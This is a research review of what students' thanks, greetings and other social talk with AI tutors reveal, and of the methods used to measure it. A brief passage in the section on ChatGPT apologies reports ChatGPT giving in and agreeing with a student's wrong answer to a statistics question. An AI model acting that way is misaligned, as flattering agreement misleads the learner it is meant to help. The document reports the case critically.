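The classifier finds 450 of the 500 messages that contain thanks, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,500, adding 475 false alarms. Only about 49% of its 925 flags are correct, and counting them all would suggest that 9.25% of messages contain thanks when the true figure is 5%. The classifier's kappa against the true labels would still be 0.61, high enough to count as "substantial" agreement.

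The rarer the cue, the larger the share of flags that are false. In the American ChatGPT histories, thanks appeared about 0.3 times per hundred messages. At that rate, only about 5% of the same classifier's flags would be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If a cue appears in one message per thousand and the classifier wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other messages, about half of its flags will be false.

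Fortunately, researchers can recover the true rate if they know the two error rates. The flagged share is made up of real cases that the classifier caught and other messages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

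true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0425 / 0.85, which is 5%.

This kind of correction can change an estimate substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 British police incident logs. When the researchers used human checks to adjust for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 22.9%, plus or minus roughly four points.

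The estimated true rate depends on accurate error rates. If the specificity in the thanks example were 93%, the same 9.25% of flags would imply a true rate of 2.7%. If it were 97%, the true rate would be 7.2%. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within two percentage points takes about 450 hand-labelled messages without the cue. Those messages need to resemble the ones the classifier will count, because an error rate measured on one chatbot's users may not hold for another's.

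Shao and colleagues' 5.6% figure cannot be corrected in this way, because nobody has measured the classifier's error rates. If the classifier caught 90% of the polite conversations but wrongly labelled 5% of the others as polite, the true share would be only 0.7%. If it still caught 90% but wrongly labelled 1%, the true share would be 5.2%. The finding that most people are not especially polite to Claude would hold in both cases, but the 5.6% figure might be wrong.

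Comparisons between groups need extra care because a classifier may make more mistakes in one group than in another. For example, students with a chatty tutor might joke more, and their sarcastic thanks would then cause more false alarms in that group. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines three differences between experimental groups, of about 2, 7 and 17 percentage points. If each group's rate could be wrong by five points, only the largest difference would be certain to keep its direction.

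The formula also corrects only the total, so researchers cannot use it to identify which 450 of the 925 flags are right. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to link an individual student's politeness to exam results, or to infer from it how the student sees the tutor. It is equally serious for school products that have a duty to monitor pupils' emotional engagement, because each false alarm is about a particular child.

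### Detecting human-like wording from the tutor

The tutor's messages need a different codebook. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 types of expression that can make text seem human. The team collected 395 chatbot replies from 50 sources, including news articles, research papers and social media posts, in which someone had described a chatbot as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each reply, and the team kept adding sources until they stopped finding new types.

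The types in DeVrio and colleagues' taxonomy include expressions of emotion, intention, vulnerability and relationships. Claims of understanding, such as "I understand how frustrating algebra can be", come under intelligence. DeVrio and colleagues also offer five broader questions to ask of any reply: does it suggest an inner life, a social position, a physical existence, independence or skill in communicating?

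Some types of expression in the taxonomy are useful in a tutor. Phrases such as "might not" and "not quite sure" count as human-like because they suggest that the program can judge the limits of its own knowledge, but they may also discourage a student from trusting a wrong answer. A developer who removed every expression in the taxonomy would remove some helpful warnings.

DeVrio and colleagues chose striking cases on purpose, many from Microsoft's Bing Chat and the companion app Replika, and none from a program built for teaching. Their taxonomy provides a vocabulary, but no estimate of how often tutors use each type. The lines between types aren't firm, since people differ in what they find human-like. Researchers who apply such categories still have to make many judgements by hand. For *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), two people coded each reply separately and then discussed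 their disagreements.

A student's wording makes counts of these cues harder to interpret. Maeda (2025), in *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, first as interview questions and then as role-play. Prompts with social or emotional cues produced more human-like replies. If a tutor sounds warmer with a friendly student than with a blunt one, its warmth may be a result of the student's behaviour as well as a cause.

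### AnthroBench

Using language models to both hold and label the conversations is a faster way to measure a chatbot. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test for 14 behaviours. The numbers in brackets show how well human raters agreed on each behaviour, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with more than two raters.

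| Group | Behaviours, with agreement between human raters |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience (0.27), personal history (0.62), personal relationships (0.49), use of "I" and similar words (a simple count) |
| Claims to have inner states | Desires (0.23), emotions (0.31), agency (0.25) |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form (0.42), movement (0.55), senses (0.35) |
| Relationship-building | Empathy (0.11), validation (0.27), relatability (0.20), naming a friendship or romance with the user (0.10) |

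The test starts from 120 casual questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model rewrites each one for eight situations, which gives 960 opening messages. The same model then plays the user for five turns. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the test on four leading chatbots of 2024, and three models judged every reply. One judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the chatbots tested. Each judge rated each behaviour three times, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three judges found it.

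All four chatbots had similar profiles, dominated by relationship-building and the word "I". Each chatbot validated the user's feelings or opinions in more than half of its messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that asks only one question would miss many of them.

The most common behaviours are among the hardest to recognise. Human raters agreed only 56% of the time on whether a message showed empathy. The judges mostly matched people about as well as people matched each other, but when people agree so little on empathy, matching them doesn't show that the judges detect it reliably. Claims about a childhood or a family are much easier to identify, but they matter less for tutoring, where they are presumably rare. Naming a friendship or romance scored low even though raters agreed 96% of the time, because the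 behaviour is so rare that chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours affect real people. They had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini, Google's chatbot. One version had instructions to show the behaviours often, and the other to avoid them. On average, people rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They also described the first version in more human terms when writing in their own words.

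This is good evidence that the 14 behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human, and stronger validation than most detection methods receive, but it doesn't show which behaviours matter. The two versions also probably differed more than two real tutors would, since the human-like one was instructed to claim feelings and a body, and to agree if a user invited it for a run. The eight situations included planning a trip and coping with burnout, but not studying. Developers can add their own prompts to AnthroBench and use its judges on existing conversations, so they could run the same test on an AI tutor.

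## What does a student's social talk reveal about what the student thinks or needs?

Even a perfect count of every "thank you" would not explain why students typed them. Suppose an AI tutor shows Priya how to factorise a quadratic, and she replies "ok thanks". She may feel that the tutor made an effort, or she may thank people and machines alike. The explanation may have been good. She may have just told the tutor that its last answer was wrong, and want to sound less annoyed. Or she may be ending the conversation because it is time for dinner.

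A teacher would want to respond differently in each case. A student who is leaving for dinner needs nothing, but one who believes that the tutor cares may need a reminder that it is an AI.

### Five readings of "thank you"

People feel more grateful to a machine when they think of it as having a mind. TUN's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature* describes five online experiments, led by the psychologist Yen-Ping Chang, with more than 2,000 people in the United States. In one, some participants read that computers might have free will, or might soon have it, while others read a neutral description. The first group was more likely to see computers as responsive partners, and this view was associated with more gratitude and trust. Chang's team measured people's feelings but not what they type. In another experiment, people who played a game with an AI program felt more grateful when it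 helped them win more often, so useful help matters too.

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) count a message as a sign that the user sees a mind in a chatbot if the user asks for its opinion ("What do you think?"), credits it with understanding, or confides in it ("I haven't told anyone this"). They don't count "thank you", which they treat as a statement about the user's own gratitude, or a polite "How are you?" on its own. Two trained coders applied these rules to 30 user messages and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90. But this agreement about wording doesn't show what users believe because, as Yan and colleagues point out, people can write this way without believing that the chatbot has a mind, and can believe it without saying so.

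Habit is a simpler explanation. *The Hidden Costs of Gratitude* (2025) notes that many people say "thank you" without feeling especially grateful, even to each other. When TechRadar asked polite American users for their reasons in a survey, 82% said it was simply nice to say "please" and "thank you", and the other 18% said they were being careful in case of an AI uprising. The two figures add up to 100%, so the survey probably offered only those two answers, with no option to say that the chatbot had been helpful.

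People who explain themselves in their own words give a wider range of reasons. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, one thought that "please" produces better answers, and another did not want to get used to being rude. *To thank AI or not to thank* (2025) examined 287 relevant answers to a question about whether people should thank AI on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Of these, 64% were in favour, 21% were against and 15% were mixed or conditional, and the reasons varied widely.

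Even when people explain why they are polite to an AI, their motive can be unclear. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* quotes a developer who is polite because "it's how I would talk to a real person who was helping me". The developer may be polite out of habit from dealing with people, or may feel helped as if by a person.

Thanks may also mean that the student is satisfied with the answer, but giving thanks may itself make the student more satisfied. The experiment in *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* used a chat program that suggested replies for people to send. Some participants saw a suggested message of thanks, others saw a plain acknowledgement, and others saw no suggestion. After using the suggested thanks, people reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort, and they were more willing to use chatbots often.

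The remaining two readings concern the conversation itself. Students may use courtesy to help repair an exchange that has gone wrong. Ammari and colleagues describe repair as rephrasing a request, adding context or starting again, and a polite word could soften the second attempt. Students may also say "thanks" to end the conversation, without wanting a reply. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) points out that a "thank you!" at the end of a chat makes the model process another message.

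Each reading leads to a different prediction that researchers could check:

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Belief in a mind | The student thanks a tutor more after being led to see it as having feelings, and describes it that way in an interview |
| Habit | The student thanks people and other software about as often, whatever the quality of the answer |
| Satisfaction | Thanks follow correct answers more often than wrong ones, and match ratings the student gives at the time |
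| Repair | Courtesies increase just after an error, alongside a repeated or reworded request |
| Closing | Thanks come in the last message of a sitting, even after a mediocre answer |

Chat logs contain much of the evidence for whether a student's thanks signal satisfaction, repair or the end of the conversation, because they record what happened before and after. To tell whether the thanks reflect a belief about the tutor or just habit, researchers need information from outside the conversation, such as a survey or an experiment that changes what students think they are talking to.

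### The Jill Watson study

The fullest attempt to link students' wording to their opinions of an AI tutor used surveys. In *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied Jill Watson, a program that answered questions about deadlines, exams and other course arrangements on a class discussion forum for ten weeks. The class was an online master's course on human-computer interaction at Georgia Tech, with 376 students. The researchers hoped that a chatbot could eventually infer what people think of it from their messages, as people do with each other, and adjust its replies to correct any misunderstanding.

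Students rated Jill Watson in six surveys, two weeks apart, on how human-like, intelligent and likeable it seemed. The ratings fell once students had tried it. After that, its human-likeness and intelligence ratings changed modestly over the semester, while likeability stayed about the same. The researchers matched each student's posts from a two-week period with that student's next survey, which gave 551 pairs.

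The regression estimates how ratings vary with one measure of language while holding the others constant. A positive number in the table means that students who scored higher on that measure tended to rate Jill Watson more favourably.

| Measure of language | Human-like | Intelligent | Likeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: different words per post | −3.34 | −3.37 | −3.91 |
| Verbosity: average word length | −1.33 | −1.82 | −2.00 |
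| Readability: school grade needed to follow the post | 2.33 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
| Sentiment: how positive the wording is | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Diversity: how much a student's posts differ in meaning | 0.17 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Adaptability: how close question and answer are in meaning | 1.02 | 1.53 | 2.55 |

The signs of these numbers are more useful than their sizes. Ten extra words in a post can't lower a rating by 33 points, so the researchers must have rescaled at least some of the measures.

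Sentiment is the closest of these measures to social talk. Wang and colleagues scored it with VADER, which rates wording from very negative to very positive and treats words such as "thanks" as positive. Students who wrote more positively tended to find Jill Watson more intelligent and likeable, but not clearly more human-like. This fits the idea that friendly wording reflects satisfaction more than a belief that the tutor has a mind. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers did not count thanks or greetings separately. The three ratings also rose and fell together. The correlation between human-likeness and intelligence was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, so it would be hard to infer one opinion from a student's wording without also inferring the other.

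Several of the other measures may reflect how well Jill Watson worked more than how students saw it. It chose its answers from a prepared set based on the syllabus, each beginning "Hi, happy to answer your question!" One student asked it to predict what share of the class would get an A, and it replied with a link to a course survey. When a question and answer are close in meaning, the program has usually found something relevant. It probably had trouble with long, complicated posts, which is also how Wang and colleagues explain the negative results for verbosity.

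The readability result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that students who wrote more readable posts thought better of Jill Watson. But they measured readability with the Coleman-Liau index, which scores harder text higher, and they do not mention reversing the score. If they didn't, the positive numbers mean the opposite of what they conclude. The index also rises with word length, which is a separate measure in the same equation and has a negative sign. Because the two measures overlap, neither number means much by itself.

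The reported fit seems implausibly good for equations based on a few features of forum posts about deadlines. R², the share of the variation in ratings that an equation accounts for, was 0.85 for human-likeness, 0.93 for intelligence and 0.95 for likeability. One possible explanation is that the equations had no constant term, since the published results don't list one. Leaving it out can greatly inflate R², because R² then partly reflects how far the ratings are above zero. Some students must also have contributed several of the 551 pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are unless the analysis allows for it. Wang and colleagues report no test of whether the equations could predict new students' ratings, which a chatbot would have to do.

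The forum was public, so students were also writing for their classmates. Some asked Jill Watson about the meaning of life or its favourite character in *Game of Thrones*, and Wang and colleagues suspect people sometimes post such questions to be funny. The study is correlational, as they acknowledge, so it can't show whether students' opinions shaped their wording or the reverse.

Jill Watson also predates today's chatbots, which can follow a long question and hold a conversation. A student who writes three paragraphs to a current AI tutor may get a better answer than one who writes a single line, so the link between long posts and low opinions could easily have disappeared or reversed. Anyone who wants to infer students' opinions from their messages would need to estimate these relationships again for each new system.

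### One human tutor under two labels

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), Vu, Shi and Hsu varied what students believed about their tutor while keeping the tutor the same. They gave 27 introductory programming students two text-chat tutoring sessions of about half an hour each, in which the students explained in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The students believed that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same researcher played both, so about equal care went into each session. To explain the slow typing in the "AI" session, the team said it had delayed the replies to give students time to think.

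The tutor followed a flexible script in both sessions, with greetings such as "Hello! How is your day going?" and praise such as "Nice work, you did that without help!" After each session, students filled in a questionnaire. At the end, an interviewer asked them whether they had behaved differently with the two tutors.

Fourteen of the 27 reported no difference. Nine said they had been more social with the "human", using friendlier or more casual language. One student opened that session with "I'm ready for my first problem o captain my captain", and was frustrated when the tutor stuck to the script and did not play along. Eight students said they had been more direct or specific with the "AI". (Some students gave more than one answer.)

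The students' reasons show that a short, unfriendly message is hard to interpret, because it could come from a student who was taking care or from one who was leaving the work to the "AI". One student kept questions to the "AI" short to make them clear, and another checked the spelling so the program could process them more easily. Seven expected the human to understand them from less information, so they explained more to the "AI". Three did the opposite, including one who organised their thoughts before writing to the human but expected the "AI" to do the organising.

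Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection. One objected when the "AI" typed "haha", because it was not actually laughing. Another responded warmly when the "human" said hello, but wanted to get straight to the problem when the "AI" did. Other students welcomed encouragement from either tutor, and one said that praise from the "AI" made them more motivated to continue.

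The questionnaire results weakly support the same conclusion. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, identifies three basic psychological needs: *relatedness*, the sense of being connected to and cared for by someone; *autonomy*, the sense of acting by choice; and *competence*, the sense of being able to do something well.

| Questionnaire score | Median, "human" | Median, "AI" | Maximum | p-value |
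|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 19 | 16 | 24 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 11 | 10 | 12 | 0.048 |
| Support for autonomy | 29 | 27 | 36 | 0.079 |
| Competence | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.805 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the label had no effect. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. But each of the four comparisons could produce a false positive, so Vu and colleagues divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125. None of the differences met this stricter threshold. Much of the gap in relatedness came from the statements "The tutor cares about me" and "I really liked the tutor", which matches the doubts students expressed in the interviews. A real effect on relatedness is plausible, but 27 students are too few to establish it or estimate its size.

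The experiment also has design flaws. For the first ten participants, the tutor knew which label was in use, greeted students in character and used accounts named "Human Tutor" and "AI Tutor". The tutor became worried about bias, so from the eleventh participant on, the team hid the label from the tutor and used one account named "Tutor" for both sessions. Vu and colleagues found no significant change in the tutor's supportive or informal language after the switch (p = 0.787), nor in how much the two sessions differed in length or number of messages. With so few students, those checks could have missed a modest bias.

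The team also did not check whether students believed the labels. One student thought the "human" was an AI or was imitating one, which may have narrowed the differences. Others were unsure whether the label mattered, because they had worked on different problems in each session. The researcher who played the tutor also analysed the interviews.

The main gap in research on what social talk reveals is that the evidence about students' wording comes from their own accounts. Students looked through their chat logs during the interviews, but Vu and colleagues do not report how many greetings, thanks or words each student typed under each label. Counting these would be straightforward and would show whether the students who reported no difference were right.

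### People write less to an AI

A larger experiment did measure what people wrote. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) asked 334 students at German universities to get to know a partner by text. Each student answered eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, and read the partner's answer after each one. The team told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI. Six people and a language model had prepared the partners' answers in advance, and the same answers appeared under both labels.

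Participants who thought they were writing to an AI wrote 182 words on average, compared with 198 for those who thought they were writing to a person (p = 0.022). They also felt less close to their partner afterwards, at 3.72 compared with 4.17 on a scale of nine pictures showing two increasingly overlapping circles. Their feeling of closeness still grew by about one point during the conversation.

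People wrote shorter answers under the AI label, but the proportion of personal words stayed about the same. Words about the self, emotions and social life made up about 34% of what people wrote under either label, so people wrote slightly fewer of them in total under the AI label. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. In the earlier desert-survival experiment, students who believed their partner was a program also wrote less.

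The results could be different in tutoring. Several of the programming students gave the "AI" more detail because they thought it needed more, but people don't have to supply context when they share a favourite memory. The "AI" in the German experiment was also unusual. It introduced itself with a name, an age and a field of study, and described its life as a student. Some people may have felt distant because an AI was claiming to have a past. The prepared answers came from PaLM 2, a Google model already outdated when the paper came out, and didn't respond to anything the participant wrote.

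### How much can one student's messages reveal?

In the German experiment, participants with an "AI" partner wrote less on average, but answer lengths varied so much from person to person that the groups overlapped heavily, making length almost useless for judging individuals. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one with the "AI" partner would have written less about 57% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, compared with 50% by chance. Length was also a poor guide to closeness, accounting for less than 7% of the differences between people.

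Common courtesies have the same problem. If 10% of a class of 1,000 students believed that the tutor has feelings, and 60% of them thanked it, compared with 40% of everyone else, then 60 believers and 360 other students would say thanks. Believers would be only 14% of those 420 students, so a "thank you" would raise a teacher's estimate that a student holds this belief from 10% to 14%, which is hardly enough to act on. For the belief to be as likely as not, believers would have to be nine times as likely as other students to say thanks. These numbers are invented, but most plausible ones lead to the same conclusion, because so many people are polite for other reasons.

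Stronger wording, such as asking what the tutor thinks or telling it a secret, should be more informative than thanks, but it may still have several causes. Yan and colleagues ran thousands of conversations in which language models played both the chatbot and the user. The share of the user's messages that treated the chatbot as having a mind rose by 10.2 percentage points when they described the user as lacking people to talk to, and by 12.1 points when they described the user as outgoing and talkative. If real students behave the same way, a tutor that treated this wording as a sign of loneliness would often mistake talkative students for lonely ones.

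The simulations don't establish whether real students behave that way, because the results depended on which model played the user. A description of someone who fears abandonment and seeks constant closeness raised the share by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. Yan and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test on people.

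A change in one student's behaviour is probably better evidence than a comparison with classmates, because it takes the student's usual manners into account. If Priya normally thanks the tutor after every explanation and stops for a week, the cause could be frustration, a new phone with an awkward keyboard, or growing familiarity with the tutor. The change would justify asking Priya how things are going, but not recording Priya as disengaged.

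Students' explicit statements are usually more informative than their politeness. A student who writes "Thanks, but I still don't get why the sign flips" has identified what they need, and the "thanks" adds nothing to that. A bare "ok thanks" could come from a student who understands or from one who has given up. If the lesson was on factorising quadratics, the tutor can find out which by asking the student to factorise another one.

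## Do students who talk socially to an AI tutor engage more or learn more?

Students who talk socially to an AI tutor tend to use it more, but that may only be because students who send more messages have more chances to say "thanks". The studies so far don't show that social talk causes students to engage more. None of the studies that measured social talk with an AI tutor also tested what students learned.

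### Friendly students send more messages

*A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Kweon, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that answered questions for a graduate AI programming course in South Korea. Over 14 weeks, 235 of the 472 students in the study used it, with 3,869 exchanges in 916 conversations. A language model checked each conversation for greetings, thanks, humour and remarks that treated the chatbot as a person, and found them in 123 (13%). Students who talked socially averaged 27.8 exchanges over the term, compared with 11.4 for the other users.

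Kweon and colleagues conclude that students who tried to create a friendly atmosphere tended to use the chatbot more often. That describes the numbers fairly, but a gap like this would appear even if friendliness had nothing to do with use. Suppose every message has a 5% chance of containing a "thanks", no matter who writes it. A chat of n messages then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of containing at least one, which rises with n.

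| Messages in the chat | Chance of at least one "thanks" | "Thanks" per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 5 | 23% | 5 |
| 20 | 64% | 5 |
| 40 | 87% | 5 |

In a sample of 100 five-message chats and 100 forty-message chats, about 110 would contain thanks. Those chats would average 33 messages and the other 90 would average 10, even though all the students in this example are equally friendly and saying thanks has no effect on how long they stay.

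The usage figures from the South Korean course allow a rough check of how much this matters. The two averages imply that about 73 students were in the social group. If every exchange had the same 3.7% chance of containing a social cue, about 73 students would have typed at least one. Those students would average about 37 exchanges and the other users about 7. This calculation treats everyone within each of the study's four bands of use as average for that band. The real gap is smaller, so chance is more than enough to explain it. Politeness is probably partly a personal habit, which would narrow the gap because some students say hello in their only conversation and others ask dozens of questions without a greeting.

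A few heavy users also have a large effect on the averages. Six students accounted for 30% of all exchanges, and one of them had 375. If that student was in the social group, leaving them out would cut the group's average by about five exchanges.

Students also differed in ways that could affect both how polite they were and how much they used the chatbot. Those who had never written code averaged 62.2 exchanges, compared with 4.5 for advanced programmers. Students who had ever held back a question from a human instructor, for fear of being a burden or seeming silly, averaged 13.2 exchanges, compared with 7.8 for the rest. If beginners or anxious students are also more polite, politeness would be correlated with heavier use even if it didn't cause it.

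### The apologies came from ChatGPT

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* uses the ChatGPT histories of the 36 American undergraduates to study what preceded heavier or lighter use. Each message was sorted into one of five broad categories: seeking information, generating content, working on the language of a text, managing the interaction with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's own response behaviour. The researchers then counted how often more specific types of message appeared in a student's week, and used those counts to predict how much the student would use ChatGPT the following week.

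The table lists the main predictors. Each number is the estimated change in the next week's interactions when one kind of message increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Kind of message | Who wrote it | Change in next week's use |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | ChatGPT | +30.8 |
| Applying a theory or formula to a problem | Student | +17.5 |
| Asking for help to improve a piece of writing | Student | +9.2 |
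| Wrong or inconsistent answer | ChatGPT | −9.4 |
| Asking for clarification | Student | −10.0 |
| Frustration | Student | −11.9 |
| Statement that it cannot do something | ChatGPT | −12.0 |
| Correcting or rewording an earlier request | Student | −12.6 |

The strongest predictor of more use is therefore an apology from the software. The researchers coded students' gratitude separately from their humour or anthropomorphism, and neither category was a significant predictor. With so few thanks in the data, and only one label per message, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

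The researchers call their explanation "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a failed exchange put right, beyond the value of the correct answer. In one example, ChatGPT calculated an average as 11, the student asked whether it was 12.167, and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. The student went straight on to the next question.

This is plausible, but the estimate of 30.8 is hard to take literally. The average student exchanged only 293 messages in the whole record, so an extra 31 in one week would be very large. Apologies tend to occur with wrong answers, frustration and reworded requests, all of which have negative estimates in the table. If all four rose by one standard deviation in the same week, the model would predict about three fewer interactions the next week. A regression has trouble separating predictors this closely linked and can give large estimates that nearly cancel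 out.

Busy periods are another possible cause. A student with a three-week programming project will send many messages in the first week, receive many apologies, and send many more messages in the second week. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not rule this out.

The count also includes apologies that didn't fix anything. In a debugging conversation of 91 exchanges, ChatGPT apologised 15 times without producing working code, and the student gave up. In another conversation, a student insisted on the wrong answer to a statistics question until ChatGPT apologised and agreed. That student may have learned something false, which is a reason not to treat continued use as a sign of learning.

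A second analysis looked at how long students kept using ChatGPT. Writing code, preparing job applications and answering multiple-choice questions were associated with longer use, but apologies were not a significant predictor. Wrong answers were also associated with longer use, although they had predicted less use the following week. The researchers suggest that errors lead some students to check and correct ChatGPT.

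A simpler explanation for the contradiction is that the model was flawed. It had 23 predictors for 36 students, when a common rule of thumb would allow three or four. It also treated every student as having stopped when their record ended, even though the record ended because the student had handed it over. Twelve students joined the study in October 2023 and 24 in January 2024, so the length of a student's record depended partly on when they answered a flyer.

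### Relational tone and deeper questions

Labrado-Antolín (2026), in *Talking to machines*, examined both the number and the quality of students' questions. Fifteen business undergraduates each spent about 45 minutes analysing a real company's international strategy with a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, which followed a tutoring prompt written by their instructor. The results cover only the ten students whose transcripts uploaded correctly.

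Four of them used a relational tone at some point and six did not. The four relational students asked 23 follow-up questions between them, and the other six asked four. The relational group also asked more questions that invited joint thinking, such as what the chatbot thought about a company's "future risks or opportunities". Passive use was more common in the other group. (One student moved through the task by repeatedly typing "next dimension".)

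Here too, a student who writes more has more chances to sound relational. The researcher coded 8.5 passages per student in the relational group and five in the other. But how much students wrote doesn't explain the whole difference, since follow-up questions made up about two-thirds of the relational group's coded passages and about an eighth of the other group's.

A more basic problem is that Labrado-Antolín's discussion treats follow-up questions and collaboration as part of relational discourse. If asking follow-ups helps define a student as relational, then relational students will ask more of them by definition. Students also thought critically without being friendly, as neutral wording and critical thinking occurred together in 22 passages.

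Ten students are also far too few to separate the effect of tone from other differences between people. The study gives no figures for individuals, so one student who was fascinated by the company could have asked half of the 23 follow-up questions. Even if three of the four most inquisitive students were in the relational group, an overlap at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The students were volunteers, and nobody tested what they knew afterwards. The study is a reason to examine tone in a larger group, but not to tell students to be friendlier.

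### Politeness between pupils and human tutors

Researchers have much more data on tutoring between people. Lin, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *On the role of politeness in online human–human tutoring*, analysed more than 14,000 online maths dialogues between schoolchildren and paid adult tutors. They used theories from linguistics to score the politeness of both sides' messages, then compared the scores with whether the pupil solved the problem. Pupils who did better tended to be more polite at the beginning and end of sessions than pupils who failed. In successful sessions, tutors began very politely and became more direct as the work went on.

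The politeness at the end is probably a result of success, since people thank someone who has just helped them. *Investigating the Role of Politeness in Human-Human Online Tutoring* (Lin, Lang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that students were more polite at the end if they had solved the problem.

This kind of reverse causation can produce a strong correlation. Suppose 100 pupils solve a problem and 100 do not, and 60 of those who solve it say thanks at the end, compared with 30 of those who don't. Of the 90 pupils who say thanks, 67% have solved the problem, compared with 36% of the 110 who don't say thanks. The pupils who say thanks are almost twice as likely to have solved the problem, although they said it after finishing the work, so it could not have affected the result.

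Politeness at the beginning is more interesting because it comes before the result. But pupils who greet the tutor may differ from other pupils in ways that also affect their maths. They may be more conscientious, more confident about the topic, or returning after a good session the week before. Age could also matter, since these pupils ranged from kindergarten to the last year of high school. If pupils who greet the tutor do better only because they are conscientious and check their working, teaching other pupils to greet it will not improve their algebra.

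Students who are polite to an AI tutor might also get better help, just as a human tutor may be more patient with a pleasant student. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, simulated 18,000 conversations in which users with different levels of politeness asked three language models for help with cooking. Chattier requests that sought engagement got replies up to 90% longer than extremely terse requests did, with up to 38% more separate pieces of information but less information per word. Nobody has yet tested whether students learn more or less from such replies.

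Students may also respond differently to a tutor they believe is human, so results from human tutoring may not carry over to AI tutors. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, one researcher played both the "human" and the AI tutor. Some students worked harder for the "human" because they felt that a person was there, while others worried about making mistakes or asking too many questions. If a pupil's politeness is partly a response to being watched or judged, it may mean something different when the tutor is a program.

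### Measuring engagement at scale

Message counts are a crude measure of engagement, and Chen and colleagues show how much more researchers can get from ordinary logs. Their data covers 11,406 course enrolments by 10,629 students in 200 classes. In 39% of the enrolments, the student never used the AI tutor. For each session with the tutor, the researchers calculated ten measures:

| Type of engagement | Measures |
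|---|---|
| Behavioural | Number of exchanges; minutes per exchange; words per message |
| Cognitive | Copy-pasting; requests for a direct answer; questions aimed at understanding |
| Temporal | Week of term; whether it was exam season; time of day; whether class was in progress |

They then grouped sessions with similar measurements by clustering and found four types. "Deep" sessions (14.0%) were long and wordy, with many questions aimed at understanding. "Shallow" sessions (10.4%) were short and full of pasted text and requests for answers. The other two, "routine-learning" (44.5%) and "exam-driven" (31.2%), differed mainly in when they took place. Shallow use tended to persist. After a shallow session, the student's next session was shallow 47% of the time and deep only 8% of the time.

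Chen and colleagues left out emotional engagement because they had no reliable way to infer emotions from the logs. That was sensible, since a "thank you" can mean many things, but the largest of these studies therefore has no information on whether students were interested, bored or fond of the tutor. The researchers also had no official course grades, so they could not check whether deep sessions led to more learning. They chose the classes that used the tutor most, so the percentages may be different elsewhere.

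The cognitive measures depend largely on keywords. A phrase such as "why does" counts towards understanding, even if the student pasted it from a worksheet. Social talk can distort the behavioural measures. Most of these sessions are very short, so sending "thanks!" as a separate message can make a session look much longer, even though the student has done no more work.

Long conversations are not always a good sign. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined 142,526 queries from cybersecurity students to an AI tutor and found two kinds of long conversation. In "proactive" ones, students directed the problem-solving and asked specific questions. In "reactive" ones, where students could be just as friendly, they pasted in large amounts of material, repeatedly asked the tutor to check their work, and left the debugging to it.

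What students ask for seems to matter for their results, though the findings are mixed. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) summarises a study in which higher-scoring students did more reflecting and evaluating with a chatbot, while lower-scoring students focused on finding answers. It also describes a new analysis of the StudyChat records from Massachusetts. Students had higher average grades when explanations made up more of the AI's replies, and lower grades when pasted assignment text made up more of their own messages. But in a broader model of students' strategies, no predictor of grades was significant.

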